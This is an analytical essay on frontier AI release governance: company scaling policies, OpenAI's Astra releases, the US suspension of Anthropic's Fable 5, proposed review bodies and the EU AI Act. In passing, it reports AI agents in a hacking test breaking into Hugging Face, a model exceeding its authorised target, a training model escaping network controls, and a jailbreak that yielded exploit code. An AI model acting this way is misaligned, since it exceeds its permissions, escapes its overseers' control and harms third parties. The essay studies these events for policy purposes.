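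In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that he would pause frontier AI worldwide if it were up to him. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He supported scaling policies as a compromise, because people who thought the dangers remote could still agree that a pause would be right under certain conditions. He acknowledged the risk that governments would treat the policies as sufficient. But he expected legislators to treat the companies' policies as a minimum if stricter rules had political support, and he thought a conditional pause was better than nothing if they didn't.

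The most confident defence came from Hubinger (2023), an Anthropic researcher who had helped to draft the company's policy. *RSPs are pauses done right* argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask for that condition to go into the policies. This is logically correct, because "stop until the safeguards exist" and "continue once the safeguards exist" describe the same rule. They differ in practice when people disagree about whether the safeguards are good enough, because one side has to wait until the disagreement is settled, and under a company framework the company settles it.

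Hubinger also described a scenario that might go well, in which companies would promise to stop at certain capabilities and governments would turn the promises into law. Before scaling the most powerful models further, developers would eventually have to understand a model's inner workings well enough to show that it wasn't deceiving them. In a reply to Campos, he agreed that the existing policies were insufficient. He thought their real disagreement was over whether these policies would make better regulation easier, and he attributed Campos's pessimism to an expectation that powerful AI would arrive too soon for anyone to revise the rules.

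All four authors thought that company policies alone would not be enough. Campos also predicted that companies would not keep the commitments under pressure, while Christiano predicted that the commitments would make companies work harder on safeguards. Anthropic's record is relevant to both predictions.

### Claude Opus 4 and the pledge to pause

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, which its policy called AI Safety Level 3. They included tighter security for the model's parameters and filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had concluded that it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, but it had not shown that the model was dangerous enough to need the safeguards. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that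 the risk was high.

This result gives some support to Campos, who held that a company has failed at risk management if it cannot show that a risk is acceptably low. Anthropic failed by that standard and released the model anyway, with extra protection. But the result also undermines his remedy, because if a randomised trial could not establish whether the risk was high, it is hard to see how the company could have shown that the risk was below one in a thousand.

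Experience since then has not settled how dangerous such models are, either. Campos had informally asked forecasters and AI safety researchers about the annual chance that a model at this level would cause human extinction, and their answers ranged from well above 1 per cent to 5 per cent. Even if 5 per cent had been right, 18 months without such a catastrophe would have been about 93 per cent likely.

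The policy did affect how well the models were safeguarded when customers used them. The Anthropic employee who later led its redrafting believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) without something very like it. The work involved many teams with other priorities, and a published goal gave them a reason to cooperate. This is what Christiano meant by urgency. The employee helped design such policies and so has an interest in their success, but was unsure whether the goal deserved all the effort it received.

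Anthropic's published report on why its safeguards met the standard continued to matter after the release. When somebody proposed weakening a filter or exempting a customer, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in the next update of the report.

It is harder to tell whether any of this delayed Opus 4. Finding out would require comparing the actual release date with the date in a launch plan written before the company decided that the model needed stronger safeguards. If the two dates were the same, the framework changed the product and the justification for releasing it, but not the timing.

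In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 of the policy and dropped its pledge to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Keeping the pledge could have meant stopping development while competitors continued. Staff generally understood the next level of safeguards to mean protecting the model's parameters from theft by state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought models might well need such protection within two years. The employee in charge of the redrafting saw no plausible way to achieve it in that time without stopping development, possibly for years, or slowing it just as much.

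The old pledge also put enormous pressure on Anthropic to find that its models fell short of the next threshold, because crossing it would have required a damaging slowdown under the company's own policy. The same employee had felt this pressure but did not think that the company had made unreasonable judgements. Attaching severe consequences to a threshold can therefore make the tests for it less reliable. This is a real argument for softer commitments, though it also suits a company that wants to keep selling its models.

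Campos was right that the commitment would not hold. Anthropic did not need the white knight clause, because it could rewrite the policy before its strictest conditions took effect. Hubinger had seen an advantage in applying those conditions only to future models, because companies give up possible future income more readily than present income. But the delay also gave Anthropic more than two years to change the policy.

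Version 3.0 kept the old name but partly met Campos's other proposals. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes risk reports on its models and a plan for its safety work. Later in 2026, after giving up the pledge, it paused the general release of new advanced models. The wording of a framework is evidently a poor guide to what the company will do, since it may do either more or less than it promised.

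### One model under two names

A framework can also change who gets which version of a model. Anthropic sells one model as Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, with different safeguards. If a framework requires filters before a capability can be sold to everyone, a company can sell a filtered version widely and a less restricted one to customers it has checked. The company then has two products, whereas a yes-or-no decision on release would have given it one or none.

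The framework narrowed access if Anthropic would otherwise have sold the unrestricted model to everybody, and widened it if Anthropic would otherwise have kept the model to itself. Records of internal discussion about what to do if the filters failed would be useful evidence. A plan to launch anyway would show that the framework was used to justify the release, while a plan to cancel would show that the safeguards made the wider release possible. It would also help to know how long the filters delayed the release after everything else was ready.

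### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

Astra's case is easier to follow because OpenAI published dates. In July 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI soon found that it had a more dangerous model in development. OpenAI described these events in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra*. It announced the launch in *GPT-6 Astra*, and Ruberry (2026) reported it the same day in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*.

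| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models | Training |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused Astra work that lacked stricter security | Internal work |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and kept its largest planned training run on hold | Training of later versions |
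| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new security requirements | Training of later versions |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient | Permission to release |
| 3 September | Opened Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days | Access |

The framework probably delayed Astra's release, but not by much. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but does not give the original planned release date. Astra was still under evaluation on 7 August, so the finding announced that day cannot have delayed the launch by more than the 27 days until 3 September. Some of that time would have gone on ordinary preparation.

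The two-week training pause is weaker evidence because OpenAI says it followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Any company whose agents had just attacked another firm would have had reason to secure its systems, with or without a framework. To separate the framework's effect from that of the break-in, an outsider would need the release schedule from early August and a list of the tasks that only the Critical rating had added.

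The safeguards were expensive, which suggests they were more than paperwork. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. It also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of workloads were still on hold on 18 August.

The clearest change was in access. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Ordinary customers got a version that refused more requests, and accounts that looked risky got an even stricter one. OpenAI warned that its monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Companies don't usually inconvenience paying customers just for appearances, although restricted access to a hacking tool may also appeal to governments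 and large firms.

OpenAI also used the framework to justify the release. In a single post two days before the launch, it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level and that the model was safe enough to release. The public therefore learned for certain that the threshold had been crossed only after the company had decided that the safeguards were good enough. Outsiders had received a warning on 7 August, but they could not examine the final case before the decision.

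OpenAI then used some of the safety evidence in its advertising. On the launch page, it called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and told customers that they could delegate tasks with more confidence. It cited a test inspired by the Hugging Face break-in, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. Two days earlier, the company had reported 56 per cent for the older model on a similar test. A drop to zero from either figure would be a striking improvement, and customers have good reason to care about it. But the same test now helped both to satisfy the framework and to sell the product, so OpenAI had two reasons to want a good result.

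Hubinger had described an optimistic scenario rather than a forecast, and Astra's case matched it only in part. OpenAI paused its largest training run while it looked for more evidence that its models behaved as intended, which resembles the stop he described. It restarted the run within weeks, after meeting new security and safety requirements. His stricter condition, that developers understand a model's inner workings before going further, applied to models that might be able to take control from humans.

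### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

The strongest evidence that company standards can stop a release came on 28 September 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after internal safety tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI gave Astra as an example of a model held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards, and acknowledged that its requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Campos had expected companies to persuade policymakers that safety and capability did not conflict, but OpenAI was saying publicly that they did.

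But it is less clear that the Preparedness Framework stopped the model. OpenAI had said on 18 August that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that a model in training got past OpenAI's network controls on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the shelving became public, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on the framework that would codify this.

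So OpenAI was tightening its standards as it applied them. GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed a written requirement, or executives may have decided that they could not risk another incident. Knowing the model's score, the rule it broke, if any, and who made the decision would help show which explanation is right. If there was no written rule, the case shows that a company can exercise restraint, but it is weak evidence about whether published frameworks produce it.

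The commercial sacrifice was also limited. The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale on 17 November together with a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new flagship than if one had been released in October, and its standard prices were 20 per cent lower than those of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have used the time to fix what was wrong with GPT-6.1. It may also have had a better model nearly ready, which would have made skipping a version a small sacrifice. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed would help distinguish between these explanations.

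InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol both reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Astra was also the company's first public model to be rated High for AI self-improvement, meaning that it could speed up the development of new AI. In response, OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters, and it sold both models to ChatGPT subscribers and through its API.

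Eleven weeks earlier, a Critical rating had been a reason for delays and a phased launch. By November it applied even to the cheaper model that OpenAI recommended for everyday programming and writing. This would be expected if most safeguard work has to be done only once. OpenAI could reuse the monitoring and filters it had built for GPT-6 Astra, so the next Critical model needed less new work before release. In the earlier notation, *S* comes sooner for each new model until the framework no longer affects the release date. A model that reaches a higher threshold or gets past the existing filters would cause delays again.

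OpenAI's release of new models with safeguards it used on an earlier one could be a success for the framework, if the safeguards work as well on the new models. It could also be risk compensation, if OpenAI is relying on the safeguards to release models it would otherwise have kept back. The public ratings are the same in both cases. Repeating the same safeguard tests on each new model would help distinguish the two, especially if OpenAI set the pass mark beforehand.

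By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it reached customers. Its Safety Advisory Group may examine the conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. These arrangements create more opportunities to block a model, but only people within OpenAI or the foundation connected with it can do so.

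## Government and industry review before release

On 12 June 2026 the American government forced a frontier model off the market, a power that no company framework gives to outsiders. Anthropic had released the model three days earlier in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Yet Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that in the five weeks to mid-July, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for more outside control over releases. The review they asked for could delay releases, and their companies had the most to lose from a delay.

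### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded version, went on general sale on 9 June, while only a few partners received Mythos 5, for use in defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get past Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

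Researchers at Amazon prompted Fable 5 in a way that led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, which put both models under export controls, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The controls barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from access, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern.

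Under the directive, American customers could have kept access to both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone.

Anthropic disputed that the bypass was serious. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had already warned that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but outsiders with the Amazon report could check its claim about other models.

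The government restored access in stages, approving Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifting the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that was also true of the old safeguards, the suspension is harder to explain.

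The Commerce Department dropped the controls after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, faster reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for official testing. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort an attack needs and how easily others could discover the technique. The Amazon finding, on Anthropic's account of it, would score close to zero for added capability. A shared scale would therefore help officials decide when to act, and would also give developers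 a defence when someone reports a bypass.

The block began as a judgement about the model's safety, but it ended with the model back on sale, somewhat more restricted, and with an official opinion that its developer could quote. Testing with the government before release had also not protected Anthropic afterwards.

### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave officials 60 days to set up a review process. An earlier draft had proposed a stricter process with 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

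Officials had to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Officials also had to design a framework with developers, under which a developer may do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
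- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

Participation is voluntary for developers. The order sets no pass mark or penalty, and it rules out reading these provisions as authority for compulsory licensing or clearance. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that handed over a model for only two days would still meet the order's terms.

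The 30 days also end at the release to trusted partners, which is earlier than many summaries of the order suggest and may be well before the public release. Suppose a developer gives a model to the government on day 0, to selected banks and utilities on day 30, and to everybody else on day 60. If the developer had always planned a month with selected customers, the review didn't cause that month of delay. If it had planned to sell to everybody on day 0, the public waits 60 days, of which only 30 are government testing.

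The order also promotes deployment. One stated aim is that "the best and most secure technology is deployed rapidly". The order directs officials to help public agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A developer that takes part may meet some of its future customers during the review. In *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Tom's Hardware expected heavy criticism of the trusted-partner provision because it involves the government in companies' decisions about who gets their strongest models first.

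None of this stopped the Commerce Department from acting against Fable 5. The order's ban on compulsory licensing covers only the order's own provisions on frontier models, and the department used export-control law instead. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls of its kind. The order also gives developers no right they could enforce against the government in court. A company could therefore submit every model for the full 30 days and still receive a letter like Lutnick's.

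### Amodei's agency and Hassabis's standards body

Two days before that letter arrived, Dario Amodei had called for binding regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Frontier models would have to undergo technical testing and outside audits, and the government could shut down any that posed unacceptable risks, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026) reported. After the government blocked Anthropic's own product, the company repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said the directive had not followed a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

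By November, Anthropic had turned its ideas into a draft federal bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) shows how narrow the government's power to block models had become. The government could halt a model only if there was a foreseeable danger that it would soon cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

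Under these terms, Commerce would have had to convince a judge in June that the Amazon technique created a risk on that scale, and it would probably have lost if weaker models could do the same things. The bill would create a power to refuse and also protect developers from looser uses of that power. That protection depends on whether the bill's limits would also bind officials acting under export-control law. Baker Botts adds that the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed caused no harm near the thresholds. This suggests that refusals would be rare, though the power would still have a use, since the test concerns foreseeable risk rather than past damage.

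Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a different kind of body in July. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, and his model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers under government supervision. The AI industry would provide most of the money, and independent experts and open-source representatives would sit on the board. The scheme would work as follows:

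1. The body sets capability benchmarks. A model that scores above them is "Frontier-class", and its developer becomes a "Frontier Lab".
2. Frontier Labs voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. The tests cover cybersecurity, biological threats and signs of deception, among other things.
3. Once the assessment has proved "effective and robust", a model has to pass it before anyone can deploy it in the American market.
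4. If the dangers become serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown in development.

Models below the benchmarks would be exempt. The body would update its tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write secret ones so that developers could not train their models to pass.

The third step, making a pass compulsory, is the important one, and Hassabis did not say when it would happen. He expected that it "could quickly follow", but gave no date and no measure of when the assessment would be good enough. The companies that pay for the body might have reason to say that the assessment is not ready. TechCentral pointed out that Hassabis wanted the rules to cover every frontier model, whatever its country of origin, but did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek submit theirs.

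He told Axios that Frontier Lab status would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have" for developers. But a company would earn the status by building a model that scores highly enough on capability benchmarks, before anyone knew whether the model had passed the safety assessment. Customers could easily mistake the status for a pass in that assessment.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. According to Axios, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis disagreed mainly about whether the government itself should have the final word. Amodei would give a federal agency the power to block releases from the start, while Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews by an industry-funded body.

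### What a developer gains from a 30-day review

A developer concerned only with delay should prefer the risk of another government suspension like the one in June to a compulsory 30-day review. Even if a suspension were certain without the review, the developer would lose 18 days instead of 30. A developer would therefore need a reason other than delay to prefer the review.

Review before release might prevent longer blocks. Nobody at Anthropic could have known on 12 June that the suspension would last 18 days. If the review removes a risk, with probability *q*, of a block lasting *D* days, it saves time on average whenever *qD* is greater than 30.

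Review before release might also replace an unpredictable loss with a predictable one. A day's suspension after launch probably costs more than a day's delay before it, because by then customers have built the model into their work and salespeople have made promises. The table shows how long a suspension would have to last for the review to break even. The last column assumes an 18-day suspension and shows how many times more a day of suspension would then have to cost than a day of delay.

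| Chance of a suspension without review | Expected loss from an 18-day suspension | Block length at which the review breaks even | Cost of a suspended day at which the review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 days | 300 days | 17 times a day's delay |
| 25% | 4.5 days | 120 days | 6.7 times |
| 50% | 9 days | 60 days | 3.3 times |
| 100% | 18 days | 30 days | 1.7 times |

If a developer thinks a suspension is unlikely, the risk will affect its decisions only if it expects a suspension to be very long or very expensive. Fable's customers could use older Claude models while it was suspended, which probably reduced the daily cost of the suspension.

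The calculation changes most if the review runs alongside work that the developer has to do anyway. If a finished model needs 25 days of launch preparation, a 30-day review that starts on the same day adds only five. It then saves time on average if the chance of an 18-day suspension is above 28 per cent. If preparation takes a month, the review adds no delay. This is realistic, because Anthropic spent the month before Fable's launch strengthening its safeguards, with twice its usual number of people on the problem, and outsiders were testing them in the final weeks. The drawback for safety is that testers who start a month early are examining safeguards that the developer is still changing. To get a result on the final version, the developer has to stop changing it and wait.

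All these benefits assume that a reviewed model is safe from suspension, and the events of June are evidence against that. If a review only cuts the risk of an 18-day suspension from 25 to 20 per cent, it saves an average of 0.9 days. TechCentral said the promise of Hassabis's plan was predictability, because the body would have tested Fable 5 against published rules and had an orderly process for repairing later flaws. But Washington would have kept its export-control powers. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that the June order had become "a standing policy tool" for use against any company that becomes inconvenient. Anthropic had particular reason to worry because the Pentagon had already blacklisted it as too dangerous for the government's own use. For a developer in that position, the most valuable part of a review law might be a clause limiting what the government can do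 outside the review.

### Reviews that refuse and reviews that schedule

OpenAI published its own proposal for an outside evaluator in the week before Amodei's essay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a deployment, whereas under Anthropic's scheme the government could block or reverse one.

The arrangements described so far differ widely in what happens if testers are worried about a model. If the review can block release, the model stays off the market until its developer fixes the problem or wins an appeal. If the review only imposes a waiting period, such as 30 days, the developer decides whether to release the model once that period ends.

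| Arrangement | When the review takes place | If the model does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The developer decides |
| Hassabis's body, voluntary stage | Up to 30 days before release | The developer decides |
| Hassabis's body, compulsory stage | Before release | The model cannot enter the American market |
| Amodei's federal agency | Before release, with power to act afterwards | The government can block or reverse the release |
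| Anthropic's draft bill | Regular outside reviews | The Commerce Department can ask a judge to halt the model |
| The June directive | No set review | The Commerce Department restricts access at once |

Compulsory testing does not necessarily restrict release, because a developer may have to take a test without having to pass it. In September 2026, 22 leaders, including those of Canada, Germany and Australia, signed a call for mandatory testing before deployment, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The United States and China did not sign. Australia's later plan would require frontier companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, with significant penalties for breaches. But Piper Alderman's list of the companies' duties does not include getting approval before a release.

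A review that controls only the timing of a release can still change what a company sells. Engineers may fix problems the testers find, and executives may not want to release a model despite a written warning that could come up in a lawsuit. The findings may also reach officials who can block the model under another law. A developer that volunteers its model for review under Executive Order 14409 could give the government the evidence for an export control, so it has a reason to keep the review short or not volunteer.

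A power to refuse release may also do little if the threshold for refusal is so high that no model ever meets it. Counting refusals won't reveal this, because a developer that expects to fail may fix its model or never submit it. A pass mark published before the model is submitted would be better evidence that the review can block a release, as would a rule that the model can't be released if the testers run out of time.

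A pass also gives buyers more information when the reviewer has the power to refuse release. A hospital learns little from a model's completion of a 30-day review that every model completes, but it has some reason to trust a model that passed a review others failed. The developer can then cite the pass when selling the model. Review with the power to refuse is therefore likely both to hold back more models and to win more acceptance for the ones it lets through.

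### Supervision after release

All these plans rely heavily on what testers can learn before a model reaches the public. In *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Ion Stoica (2026) argued that this focus was misplaced. He is a computer scientist at Berkeley and a founder of several technology companies, including Arena, which ranks AI models. His article appeared in Fortune in late May, before Trump signed the executive order.

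Like Anderljung and colleagues, he argued that nobody can test a general-purpose model on everything it might do. Testers cannot certify, for example, how it will behave with a tool that nobody has invented yet. He compared AI systems with people, who are all capable of crime. Society regulates what people do and holds them responsible for the harm they cause, rather than locking them up in advance.

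Stoica proposed an "AI Safety Management System", in which independent assessors would continuously examine how AI systems behave in real use. Duties would grow with a system's impact, its autonomy and the number of people exposed to it. Developers that monitored their systems in good faith, disclosed incidents and repaired faults quickly would get a safe harbour. Tests before release would remain as a baseline. Releases would probably come sooner under this scheme than if systems had to pass a review first. Stoica also expected such clear rules to increase trust and adoption.

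Fable 5 partly supports Stoica. Thousands of hours of testing did not reveal the bypass that mattered to the government, and officials had heard of it within three days of the launch. His comparison with people is weaker. Societies require drivers and doctors to qualify before they start, as he acknowledges, and one dangerous person cannot be copied a million times. Also, no authority can recall an open-weight model once a developer has published it, however good the monitoring. In a November paper cited by Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before anyone commits an offence. He wants developers of models that combine serious cyber capability with foreseeable exposure to notify a regulator confidentially, reduce the risk and limit access, but he does not want a general licence.

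Neither a review in the last 30 days before release nor monitoring of customers' use covers incidents during testing. Both would have come too late to prevent one such incident, the July break-in at Hugging Face.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information, a technology news site, cited unnamed sources in reporting that the body's provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The fullest available account of that report is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

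The companies first wanted to build the body with the government. The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. The White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved. Congress was making little progress before the midterm elections.

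What remained was a plan for an industry body with no government oversight. This is a large departure from the model, because FINRA's authority comes from the law. Most American brokers have to belong to it, and a federal agency supervises it. The new authority would have four main jobs:

- supporting outside tests of models before deployment;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
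- working out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
- certifying auditors, whose independence from the companies would be another problem.

The working group had not agreed on whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, and some members wanted to add to its resources, which they thought were too limited for increasingly complicated tests. A second review need not delay a release if both bodies test the model at the same time, but if they test it one after the other, a developer could face two waiting periods instead of the one Hassabis had proposed.

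The authority's scope was also in dispute. It would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, but the group did not expect the first round to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models. Those developers might come under its standards later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the authority would become a barrier to rivals. But the founders' immediate problem may be that a competitor outside the scheme could release a model while they waited for their results, which would put pressure on them to keep the reviews short.

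Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who defended responsible scaling policies in 2023 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group founded by the same three companies and Microsoft, doubted that another organisation would help. This person thought companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new body in response to worries about risk. In July, Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, had argued in TechCentral that comparable international bodies in finance worked because countries faced real consequences for ignoring them, and that with voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

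The founders hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In December 2026 it apparently still existed only as a plan, and the voluntary White House accord signed in late September had not given it legal force. Nobody had publicly explained how it would enforce its standards. Without a law, the authority could not require models to pass before entering the American market, as Hassabis had proposed for the compulsory stage. Its members could promise one another not to release a model that failed, but nothing reported so far would prevent a member from leaving and releasing the model anyway.

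## How product law governs entry to the market

The European Union already has the legal power that the planned Standards Authority lacks. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, follows the pattern of older European laws on machinery and medical devices. Companies must meet certain requirements to sell in the EU, and officials can withdraw a product that fails to meet them. But the Act has separate rules for frontier models and for the products other companies build on them, and a developer can sell a frontier model without anyone's approval.

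### A frontier model under the EU AI Act

Suppose an American company finishes a general-purpose model in October 2026, having trained it with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Its duties in Europe depend on whether the model poses "systemic risk". As Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues explain in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has the capabilities to qualify if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The example threshold that Anderljung and colleagues gave was ten times as high. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model trained with less computation if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

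Some duties apply to every general-purpose model, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The developer must write technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Because this model poses systemic risk, the developer must also:

- test it, including with organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse it;
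- assess the risks and reduce them;
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack.

Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) that the risks include chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Publishing the model under an open licence would not remove the extra duties. If the company had put the model on the market before August 2025, it would have had more time to comply.

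Under the EU AI Act, a company can sell a model as soon as it has its documents, tests and safeguards ready. OpenAI and Anthropic already do much of this work under their own frameworks, so the Act delays their releases only by the time the additional European work takes. A developer with no framework would have more to do before its first European sale.

### The code of practice and the presumption of conformity

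The duties are broad, so a developer needs a way to know when it has met them. For general-purpose models, the main guide is a code of practice written by independent experts, who consulted companies and other groups. It came out on 10 July 2025, less than a year after the Act entered into force. Two chapters cover transparency and copyright, and a third, on safety and security, is meant for developers of the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the code.

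Signing the code is voluntary. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it meets the law's requirements, but Arab 48 points out that the code does not replace the law or exempt anyone from it. A signatory can still be investigated.

A harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request, offers more protection. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, explain that standards from two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, will create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but if one does, the regulator must presume that it complies unless there is evidence otherwise. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses.

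A standard like this could speed up a release, because the developer's lawyers would spend less time working out what counts as adequate and worry less about a later dispute. It would also make failures easier to prove, since an investigator could name the step the developer left out.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order the developer to correct problems. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models before or after release and can restrict access to them. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

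The office used these powers within the month, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked about security, independent evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. Mondaq says the office sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself. Receiving a request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

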